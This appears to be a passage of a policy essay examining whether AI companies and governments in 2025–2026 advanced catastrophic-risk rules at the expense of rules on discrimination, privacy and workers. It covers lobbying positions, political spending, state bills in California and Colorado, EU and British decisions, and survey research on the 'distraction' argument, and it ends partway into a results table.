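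Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the "clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). OpenAI objected that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks that worried the legislators. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, likened the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

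Fowler's objection deserves an answer, since delaying a defensive tool can do harm. It also fits the wider charge that companies cite safety to oppose rules, though this rule was itself a safety rule. By September OpenAI was saying it supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts bill, which probably means the annual audits and not the reviews every 120 days.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from Congress

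Both companies published federal proposals in June 2026 that would let Congress override some state laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a comprehensive federal framework first, and then for Congress to preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States could still act in other areas, "including youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education and literacy".

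Discrimination, hiring and consumer privacy are not on that list. The word "including" suggests that the list only gives examples, so the omission is not a request to cancel state civil rights rules. But OpenAI does not say in the blueprint whether it would defend Colorado's rules on automated decisions.

Anthropic (2026) was much more specific in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. Even then, preemption should cover only functions that Congress has expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk and licensing evaluators. Anthropic also wanted courts to infer no further preemption and to resolve ambiguities in favor of the states. This position contradicts the Washington Legal Foundation's argument for implied preemption. It would also protect from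 preemption a state rule requiring developers to test hiring models for bias.

Anthropic's companion piece, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for "surgical" preemption that leaves states free to regulate areas such as child safety and consumer protection. The company took this position while President Trump was pressing Congress to override state rules (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Anthropic's leaked draft bill kept this narrow approach to preemption. Anthony Cimino, the company's federal affairs head, later said the bill put the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz).

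The two companies also disagreed about federal power over model releases. OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before release, but not to approve or block them. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Anthropic thought there should be some way to block or deter dangerous releases, and set out several options.

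The preemption clause in the June Obernolte-Trahan draft was much broader than OpenAI's own request, but OpenAI's Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" and thought many of its provisions "worthy of support", without saying which. OpenAI also says it supports requiring AI tools to mark the images and audio they generate, yet the draft would have cancelled part of a California law that requires this. Lehane raised no objection to the preemption clause, although he was addressing legislators who were still deciding how broad it should be. He may have disliked the clause but thought the rest of the draft was good enough to encourage.

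In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four more California bills. Three concerned AI auditors, independent assessors and screening of gene synthesis. The fourth would require age checks, risk assessments and parental controls for children's companion chatbots. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills but reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal addresses catastrophic risk and would not change state privacy or hiring laws.

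### What they say about other harms

OpenAI's June agenda covers present harms as well as catastrophic risks. The company supports limits on targeted advertising to minors, criminal penalties for distributing fake intimate images, labels on some AI-made political advertising, and electricity tariffs that make data centers pay for the costs they create.

OpenAI's agenda has no item on discrimination, on automated decisions about jobs or loans, or on the privacy of adults. OpenAI would restrict the sale of a 15-year-old's personal data, but the agenda doesn't cover the sale of an adult's. The shorter list of priorities on OpenAI's website in September also left out these subjects. OpenAI describes the agenda as "not exhaustive", so it may well have views on them that the agenda doesn't include. The omissions don't show that OpenAI opposes such rules, but the agenda does show what the company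 has chosen to campaign for.

Anthropic's framework has a similar gap, although the company asks Congress to let the states fill it. The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. In the summer of 2026, Maxwell Zeff wrote in a WIRED newsletter that voters worry more often about job losses, data centers in their communities and the effects of chatbots on children, and that no frontier lab had mounted a comparable legislative campaign on these issues. Fernandez told him that Anthropic was "eager to engage with lawmakers" on other issues and was already having those conversations.

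Anthropic has at times done more about privacy by limiting how customers use its models than by lobbying. It refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. The refusal hurt the company and is good evidence that it takes surveillance seriously. It does not show whether Anthropic would support a privacy bill that restricted its own use of data.

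In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google proposes a new regulatory organization for frontier AI. For uses of less capable models, it says the federal government does not need new regimes "that duplicate or conflict with existing law". Google would instead rely on existing laws and amend some of them.

This is the clearest statement by any of these companies that frontier AI needs a new regulator and everyday software does not. The position has some merit, since employment law already forbids discrimination, whether by a manager or a program. But rejected applicants often cannot find out that a program scored them, and a law requiring notice or a bias test would add to civil rights law without duplicating it. Google's wording would allow such a rule as an amendment, so the extent of its opposition depends on which amendments it would accept.

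Microsoft's position is less clear. Its president, Brad Smith, complained in July 2026 that companies faced "regulation without transparent or complete rules", but the company still stands by a 2023 blueprint that called for licensing highly capable models. Its lobbyists worked for the moratorium, which suggests that it would give up state rules on other harms. However, it has been less combative than Meta and did not formally oppose SB 1047.

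The companies' silence on privacy and discrimination rules matters partly because they speak so readily about other laws. A state legislator with a bill on hiring software can expect employers to complain, and it would help her if a model's developer said publicly that the bill was workable. So far, developers have spent that kind of effort on catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell general models, so they may see hiring rules as their customers' business. They have less excuse for neglecting privacy, since chatbots collect a great deal of personal information from their users.

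### Political spending

Two networks of political groups have spent the most to influence AI regulation. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from Brockman, OpenAI's president, and from OpenAI investors including Andreessen Horowitz. Its backers committed about $100 million to oppose AI regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such spending as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules. In July 2026, Anthropic announced a second gift of $20 million to that network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, bringing its total giving to $40 million.

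*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gift on elections. Even with that condition, a gift that pays for lobbying can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network. In Massachusetts, where legislators were weighing the reviews that Anthropic supported, the company's employees gave more than $64,000 to candidates and political committees, according to *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026).

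OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it has given nothing to super PACs (groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), candidates or campaigns, and that Brockman, its president, supports Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It is therefore unfair to treat every Leading the Future advertisement as OpenAI policy. But a legislator who sees a group he funded attack a colleague may not be reassured by that distinction.

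Meta put "tens of millions" of dollars into its own super PAC to fight state AI laws and created another for California. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. That total includes both Anthropic's money supporting regulation and Andreessen Horowitz's money opposing it.

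The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count from federal records. About 42% of that, $21.3 million, went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a law on catastrophic risk. The industry's wealthiest political group tried to defeat him, which strongly suggests that some of the industry considers such laws a threat, rather than a harmless substitute for rules on privacy and bias.

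After the Bores race, the networks became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had pulled back because the public was growing more hostile to AI.

### The companies on the four-part test

The table applies the four-part test for using safety arguments against other rules. OpenAI needs two rows because its position changed so much.

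| Actor | Invokes catastrophe | Supports public oversight of it | Opposes rules on other harms | Links the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Weakly: mostly voluntary testing | Yes: sought relief from state rules, backed the moratorium | Partly: offered testing in exchange for relief |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear: praised the June House draft, but backs several rules on present harms | No clear link |
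| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No: asks Congress to leave such state laws in force | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes, though it has fought particular bills | Yes: wants to override state privacy laws and avoid some new rules on applications | No: cites existing law and effects on industry |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Yes, through lobbying for the moratorium | No |
| Meta | Rarely | No, apart from faint praise for SB 53 | Yes | No |
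| Andreessen Horowitz | No | No | Yes | No |
| TechNet and NetChoice | Rarely | No | Yes | No |

No actor clearly meets all four conditions. OpenAI in 2025 comes closest, but falls short mainly because it offered so little oversight. The conditions were designed to identify safety laws that displace other rules, and OpenAI's proposal would have displaced those rules without a safety law. A critic could reasonably say that a company that offers voluntary testing in exchange for the removal of state law is behaving worse than one that offers binding audits.

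Google supports safety rules and opposes some others. Microsoft probably does too, but the evidence is thinner. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the trade groups oppose both kinds of rule, as safety advocates said in 2023. Anthropic supports safety rules and says little about other AI rules, except that states should be free to make them. OpenAI has moved toward Anthropic's position, but its support for state authority is vaguer and more recent.

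Musk's xAI, a smaller developer, shows that the first three conditions can easily occur without the fourth. Musk endorsed SB 1047, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. xAI has since challenged several state laws in court, including a Colorado law that it said restricted how developers design AI systems. In that case, it argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That argument doesn't depend on concern about catastrophic risk, even though xAI's overall record looks like that of a company using such risk to avoid other regulation.

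## Have catastrophic-risk rules advanced while discrimination and privacy rules stalled?

On September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from firing people based solely on a computer's output. For about a year, those decisions were good evidence for critics' claim that lawmakers would regulate disasters that hadn't happened but not harms already occurring. But in September 2026, Newsom signed a narrower version of the vetoed bill and, on the same day, a law meant to keep dangerous synthetic DNA from people who might misuse it.

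The gap between the two kinds of rules is wider outside California. Colorado repealed its law against algorithmic discrimination before it took effect, the European Union agreed to postpone its rules on hiring software, and Britain told its AI safety institute to stop working on bias. Catastrophic-risk rules have done somewhat better overall, but the people who stopped the other rules mostly talked about the rules' cost, their breadth and their effect on innovation, and hardly ever about catastrophe.

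### California in 2025

The vetoed bill was SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that the bill would have required employers to get a person's input before disciplining or firing anyone, and banned them from using software to punish workers for unionizing or to infer workers' religion. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says it would also have required employers to tell workers and job applicants in writing when they used AI in employment decisions.

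Newsom said he shared the concern about harm to workers but called the restrictions "overly broad". He also objected to "unfocused notification requirements", which, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, would have covered even basic scheduling software. According to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), he also thought that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would already cover part of the problem.

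The complaint about notices is fair, since workers who get a notice about every calendar program will stop reading them. The point about the privacy agency is also partly right. The agency finished its rules that September, and from January 2027 larger businesses will have to tell people when they use software to make major decisions about jobs, loans or housing. Those rules were a reason to trim SB 7, but they didn't justify leaving workers at smaller firms without protection.

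Employers had lobbied hard for the veto. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) thanked the governor for listening to a "broad, diverse coalition" that opposed the bill's "sweeping approach". State senator Steven Choi (2025), in *Veto Request*, complained that the bill regulated private businesses of all sizes and even low-risk uses of software. Neither objection relied on claims about catastrophic risk.

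A more ambitious bill, AB 1018, stalled the same autumn. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025) explains that the bill covered decisions about apartments, school admissions and jobs, and would have put duties on both developers and deployers. The Assembly had passed it 50 to 16. CalMatters (2025) reported that the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, held it over until 2026 to allow further talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents.

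In a record of legislators' votes, CalChamber (2025) said it opposed AB 1018 because it expected the bill to create significant liability and raise costs, which would be passed on to consumers. It also thought the bill would hinder useful software that speeds up loan approvals or catches fraud. Fraud detection is a kind of safety, but it has little to do with preventing mass deaths.

Newsom's veto of SB 274, a privacy bill, shows the same difference. The bill would have set a default limit of 60 days on how long public bodies could keep data from license plate readers. In his veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), Newsom argued that police might need older data for cold cases and that limits on sharing could hamper them during a highway shooting. He also mentioned the cost of audits. His public safety argument may well be sincere, but it concerns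 ordinary crime rather than catastrophic risk from AI.

Newsom also rejected SB 771, which would have made social media platforms liable when their algorithms spread content that violates civil rights laws. He called the bill "premature" and wanted the state to find out first whether existing civil rights law was enough. Casper and colleagues criticize this kind of demand for evidence, and their criticism applies here because no one had a new duty to gather it.

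Some bills on present harms became law in 2025, but the broadest did not. On the day he vetoed SB 7, Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter chatbot bill for children.

### California in 2026

California's new No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, write that no other state has such a ban. If an employer relies primarily on the software, a person must corroborate its output. The employer must then notify the worker and, on request, describe the data it used.

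Suppose a warehouse's software ranks packers by speed and recommends firing a woman whose scanner was broken for a week. A manager must now check the recommendation against other information before acting on it. If the manager fires her anyway, she can ask what data the decision used and may discover that a week is missing. The safeguard is weak because it relies on the manager, who could approve 50 such recommendations in an afternoon with little thought.

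SB 947 is narrower than SB 7. It covers discipline and firing, so it does not protect applicants rejected by software. CalChamber still led the opposition, arguing that the bill had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Nearly the same complaint had succeeded a year earlier.

Newsom signed several other rules on present harms. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists rules that require employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, and developers of clinical software to take reasonable steps against known or predictable bias. Tobey and colleagues identify the second rule as SB 503. The June House draft would probably have cancelled this kind of bias rule on developers.

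Another new law bans workplace tools that use AI to read employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, except to ensure safety. A third, SB 1119, requires companion chatbot companies to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. It also lets children who suffer actual harm sue. WilmerHale notes that this is unusual, because the other new laws leave enforcement to officials.

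Privacy had a more mixed year. Californians can now ask a business to delete personal information it obtained from other sources, as well as information it collected directly from them, and data brokers must process deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45. But the legislature also took away people's right to sue under a part of the state's wiretapping law that plaintiffs had used against website tracking. In *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, Alajaji (2026) welcomes the workplace laws but reports serious concerns about the future of privacy protection in the state. Alajaji writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that monitored nearly 100 bills over the two-year session.

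AB 1018 came back in August in a much smaller form. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), by the Southern California business group OCBC, says the bill's author had removed the impact assessments and outside audits. People would have received most of their rights only after a decision went against them. OCBC called these changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill, citing cost, the risk of lawsuits and a patchwork of state rules.

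The bill almost certainly died without a vote of the full Senate. CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) records its last action on August 30, when it was still waiting for that vote. The session ended the next day, and the tracker GovBuddy (2026) still showed no vote on September 1. Tobey and colleagues do not include it among the bills that passed. Nobody has to explain why a bill never got a vote, so the best available guide to the reason is what its opponents had been saying for two years.

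A bill on state agencies' own automated decisions, SB 1248, had stopped even earlier, when the Senate Appropriations Committee held it in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026). That committee reviews what bills would cost the state, so cost was probably the reason.

SB 947 was narrower than SB 7, which had failed, but politics probably also helped it succeed. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had asked Newsom to sign nine AI bills and had said that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two, both of which would have protected health care workers.

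Business groups were still getting bills weakened before they reached the governor. CalChamber (2026) told its members in July that amendments had removed the "most onerous provisions" of AB 1979, a bill on AI in health care, after which CalChamber dropped its opposition.

### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 law, which would have imposed a duty of reasonable care, is the best example of a discrimination rule that failed. The legislature delayed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026, and then repealed it in May 2026. As the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) points out, the law will never take effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027.

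Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law with reservations and spent two years asking legislators to change it. He also supported the proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Colorado's law was the best known of the state laws at stake.

In April xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also said he would not enforce the law that summer while the replacement was pending. Legislators introduced the replacement on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

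The reasons on record for rewriting Colorado's AI Act are overregulation, free speech and an objection to diversity policy. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to growing concern about overregulation. xAI's lawsuit invoked free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the rewrite dropped a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged. Colorado has no law on catastrophic risk, so no such law could have displaced the original act.

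The replacement law keeps some of the repealed law's protections. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a company must tell people when it uses automated technology in a decision about a job, a loan, housing or several other things. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days. The person can correct wrong data and ask for human review.

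These rights help when the software gets someone's data wrong. They help much less with discrimination, because one applicant cannot see a pattern that appears only across thousands of applications. The 2024 law would have required companies to look for such patterns through impact assessments and risk-management programs, but the new law drops both requirements. The new law also exempts many industries, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, a company that can fix a violation gets 60 days to do so before the attorney general may sue. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation.

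Even so, the replacement had support from civil rights groups as well as industry. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) records that the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability coalition and the Colorado Technology Association testified for it. Consumer Reports, a union of communications workers and the state Chamber of Commerce all wanted amendments. The Senate passed the final text by 34 votes to 1. Some of those supporters probably preferred modest rights in force to strong ones that a court had blocked.

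In 2026, Colorado's legislators also considered three bills to restrict police access to data that could identify people, including one on license plate cameras. They postponed all three indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*.

### New York and Illinois

Illinois's rules on AI discrimination in hiring were already in force when the state added its catastrophic-risk law, which did not change them.

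New York is closer to the pattern the critics describe. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act and vetoed a broad health privacy bill. But a year earlier she had signed a law that makes state agencies disclose their automated decision software and keep people in charge of it, and New York City already required bias audits of hiring software. The health privacy bill would have covered many apps and websites, while the RAISE Act covers a few very large developers, so the privacy bill was always likely to meet more resistance.

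### The White House

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws in general and singled out Colorado's by name. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. Trump argued mainly that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down. He also objected that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results.

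The complaint is exaggerated, but there is a real problem behind it. Suppose a lender's model predicts repayment accurately and approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another because their incomes differ. A law that required equal approval rates would make the lender approve some people the model rates as worse risks. But Colorado's law required reasonable care. A company could have shown that by checking, for example, whether postal codes added nothing to the prediction except a link to race, in which case removing them would not make the model's output false.

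The order called for a federal law that would override state AI laws. It told officials to exempt some subjects, such as child safety and states' own use of AI, but did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk such as SB 53. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework for Congress, which proposed barring states from regulating AI development and opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. The order and the framework offered little safety regulation, so they do not look like an attempt to trade present-harm rules for safety rules.

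The administration became more interested in dangerous models that summer. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. At the end of September, he hosted AI executives at the White House and said they all made a "morally binding" agreement on AI safety there. WilmerHale describes the executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026) notes that Newsom signed the California worker laws the day after the meeting.

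The federal executive has treated the two kinds of harm differently. It asked companies to cooperate on catastrophic risk, while it went to court against a state's discrimination law. But its safety measures were mostly voluntary, with the exception of the export controls it used against one Anthropic model that June.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act applies in stages, and the first stage addressed present harms. Since February 2025 the Act has banned several practices, including most software that infers workers' emotions and the building of face databases from pictures copied off the internet, as Clearview AI does. Duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The rules on high-risk systems such as hiring software, including requirements on biased data, were due to apply in August 2026.

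In May 2026 the EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay those high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The agreement moved the date for hiring and credit software to December 2027. The European Commission had said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and that Europe had to reduce the burden on its businesses. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models still began on schedule in August 2026.

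The schedule has a practical explanation, though it closely matches what the critics describe. The high-risk rules cover thousands of products in many industries and depend on detailed standards, which were late. The duties on the largest models cover a handful of companies and rely on a code of practice, which was finished by July 2025. A regulator who cared equally about catastrophic risk and discrimination could have ended up with the same timetable, though one who cared a lot about discrimination might have pushed harder to get the standards finished.

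The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is better evidence for the critics. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. In the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters moved it to a list of risks that developers need only consider. The final code names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide that they have found none.

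The change had a legal reason. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination isn't specific to those models, since a small program that ranks résumés can discriminate just as badly as a large one. But the argument isn't conclusive, because some discrimination does depend on how widely a general-purpose model is used. If 1,000 employers buy products built on the same model, a bias in that model could shut the same person out of all 1,000, which no employer's own program could do.

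The two European decisions are worse together than separately. Leaving discrimination mainly to the high-risk rules was reasonable when those rules were a year away. After the delay, developers of general-purpose models had a weak duty to consider discrimination, and the companies that used the models to screen applicants had no high-risk duties until the end of 2027, although European privacy and equality law still applied to them.

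In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to help with weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Unusually, the government gave the seriousness of other dangers as its reason for dropping work on bias.

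The institute does research and cannot fine anyone, so the decision did not remove a legal protection. But Britain relaxed one a few months later with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organizations use software alone for a wider range of important decisions if they tell the people affected and let them contest the result with a human. The government defended the act as good for economic growth and public services. Britain had no law on catastrophic risk that year.

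### Did safety arguments make the difference?

The table lists the rules that failed or were set back, with the reasons that officials or opponents gave. Where nobody had to give a reason, it lists the organized opposition's arguments instead.

| Rule | Outcome by late 2026 | Who stopped or weakened it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 7, automated management | Vetoed in 2025; narrower SB 947 signed in 2026 | Newsom, with business support | Too broad; partly covered by privacy rules |
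| California AB 1018, automated decisions | No recorded Senate vote before the session ended | More than 70 opponents, many of them businesses | Cost, liability, patchwork |
| California SB 771, civil rights and platforms | Vetoed in 2025 | Newsom | Premature |
| California SB 274, license plate data | Vetoed in 2025 | Newsom | Solving crimes; cost |
| Colorado's 2024 discrimination law | Repealed before it took effect; lighter law from 2027 | Legislature and Polis, during a lawsuit by xAI | Overregulation, free speech, equal protection |
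| EU duties on high-risk systems | Delayed to December 2027 for hiring and credit | EU institutions | Late standards; burden on business |
| Discrimination in the EU code of practice | No longer a risk that signatories must always assess | The code's drafters | The Act's definition of systemic risk |
| Bias research at Britain's institute | Dropped in 2025 | British government | Focus on the most serious risks |

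Only the British decision was clearly made to put graver dangers first, and it ended a research program rather than a rule. The change to the European code comes close, because it separated discrimination from the risks its drafters treated as systemic. In the other six cases, the stated reasons were the usual arguments against regulation. A business group has little reason to hide a safety argument that might persuade a governor, although people can conceal their motives.

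The number of companies affected explains a good deal of the difference. The main duties in SB 53 fall on a few very large developers, while SB 7 applied to every employer in California. If a safety law cost 10 developers $5 million each and a rule on hiring software cost 50,000 employers $10,000 each, the safety law would cost $50 million in total and the hiring rule $500 million, even though each employer would pay very little. Unlike the developers, the employers also have a local chamber of commerce in every legislator's district.

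But the number of organizations a bill covers cannot be the whole explanation. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which covered only a few developers, yet he signed SB 947, which covers employers throughout the state. Having many opponents makes a bill harder to pass, but determined unions can make up for that.

Less demanding bills also seem more likely to pass. SB 53 passed after its sponsor gave up the strongest parts of SB 1047. Colorado kept notices and appeals but dropped the duty to prevent discrimination. The No Robo Bosses Act succeeded on its second attempt, without the broad notice requirements. For both catastrophic risks and present harms, the versions that survived mostly required companies to disclose information or follow a procedure, and legislators dropped much of what would have held companies responsible for results. A critic who compares SB 53 with the original Colorado law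 is therefore partly comparing a weak rule with a strong one. AB 1018 is an exception, because it died even after losing its audit requirements.

Concern about competitiveness is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two kinds of rule. A legislator who worries about driving companies away has at least as much reason to fear a law on frontier developers, who could in principle move, as one on California's warehouses, which can't. The concern does help to explain why both kinds of rule have struggled. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that the reports of 18 state committees on AI consistently stressed benefits over risks, and that their discussion of risks tended to be cursory.

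Opposition to "woke AI" explains why the Trump administration chose Colorado as its main target. In July 2025 Trump had ordered federal agencies to avoid buying AI models he considered ideologically biased, and the December order made a similar argument about false results. The catastrophic-risk laws met no comparable opposition, because plans for preventing nerve gas attacks are not seen as diversity policies. This gave safety rules a political advantage among Republicans, but it does not explain the vetoes by Newsom, a Democrat who readily quarrels with Trump.

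California passed more protections for workers, patients and children in 2026 than in 2025, along with new measures on AI audits and synthetic DNA. Several alarming incidents had made dangerous AI much more prominent by then, so if talk of catastrophe were holding back other rules, those protections should have fared badly. This doesn't prove that the two causes help each other, since it is one state in one year and the unions' campaign happened at the same time. But it is hard to believe that concern about catastrophe strongly displaced other rules in California, the state that has done the most on both.

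Signing a famous safety law may have made it easier for Newsom to veto a worker protection bill two weeks later, because nobody could accuse him of ignoring AI altogether. Nothing he wrote in 2025 shows that he reasoned this way, though he probably wouldn't have written it down if he had. By September 2026 his office was presenting the limits on automated firing as part of the state's "AI safety framework", which gave him a reason to sign both safety and worker protection laws.

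## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Hardly anyone who blocked a rule on discrimination or privacy in 2025 and 2026 cited catastrophic risk as the reason. Talk of catastrophe could still have hindered those rules by taking up lawmakers' attention. A senator who spends a year learning about engineered viruses has less time for hiring software, and a bill to regulate that software can fail from neglect even if she never opposes it.

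### The distraction argument

Most versions of this argument are about existential risk, which in this debate usually means human extinction, the extreme end of catastrophic risk. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* complained that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply). According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial objected partly because doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which weakens calls for regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad has since added that such talk gives politicians an excuse for neglecting current problems.

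Swoboda and colleagues turn these complaints into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, where they argue for self-regulation.
3. AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
4. Politicians focus their proposals on AI that does not exist yet.

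The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from those harms.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of catastrophe. It also explains why more people began to worry about extinction. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they already had money and access. An industry also doesn't need to warn of catastrophe to influence policy, since the tobacco and energy industries dominated it by playing risks down.

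Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer debate toward future risks. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. This part of their case is weaker now, because by 2026 the leading developers were campaigning for laws on catastrophic risk and saying much less about privacy or discrimination.

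Some who doubt that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms point out that in 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite search trends and continued funding for AI ethics groups as signs that interest in present harms held steady or grew.

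That evidence is weaker than it looks, because we can't tell from it what would have happened without the talk of catastrophe. Suppose a legislature held 6 hearings on AI in 2022, all on present harms, and 20 in 2024, half of them on catastrophe. Hearings on present harms rose from 6 to 10, while their share fell from 100% to 50%. Someone who thinks the legislature would have held 20 hearings anyway, all on present harms, will say catastrophe displaced 10 of them. Someone who thinks fear of catastrophe got legislators interested in AI will say it added 4 hearings on present harms.

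Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction, so people with different worries would want developers to work on different things. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so critics may not regard the paper as neutral.

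Critics also don't need to show all four effects. They would only have to show that attention is limited, that talk of catastrophe takes some of it from present harms in particular, and that people would otherwise have been better protected from those harms. The answer may differ for readers, editors, funders and legislators.

### Experiments on readers

The best evidence is about how talk of catastrophe affects readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

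Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main measures were whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how reading the existential headlines affected the ratings.

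| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
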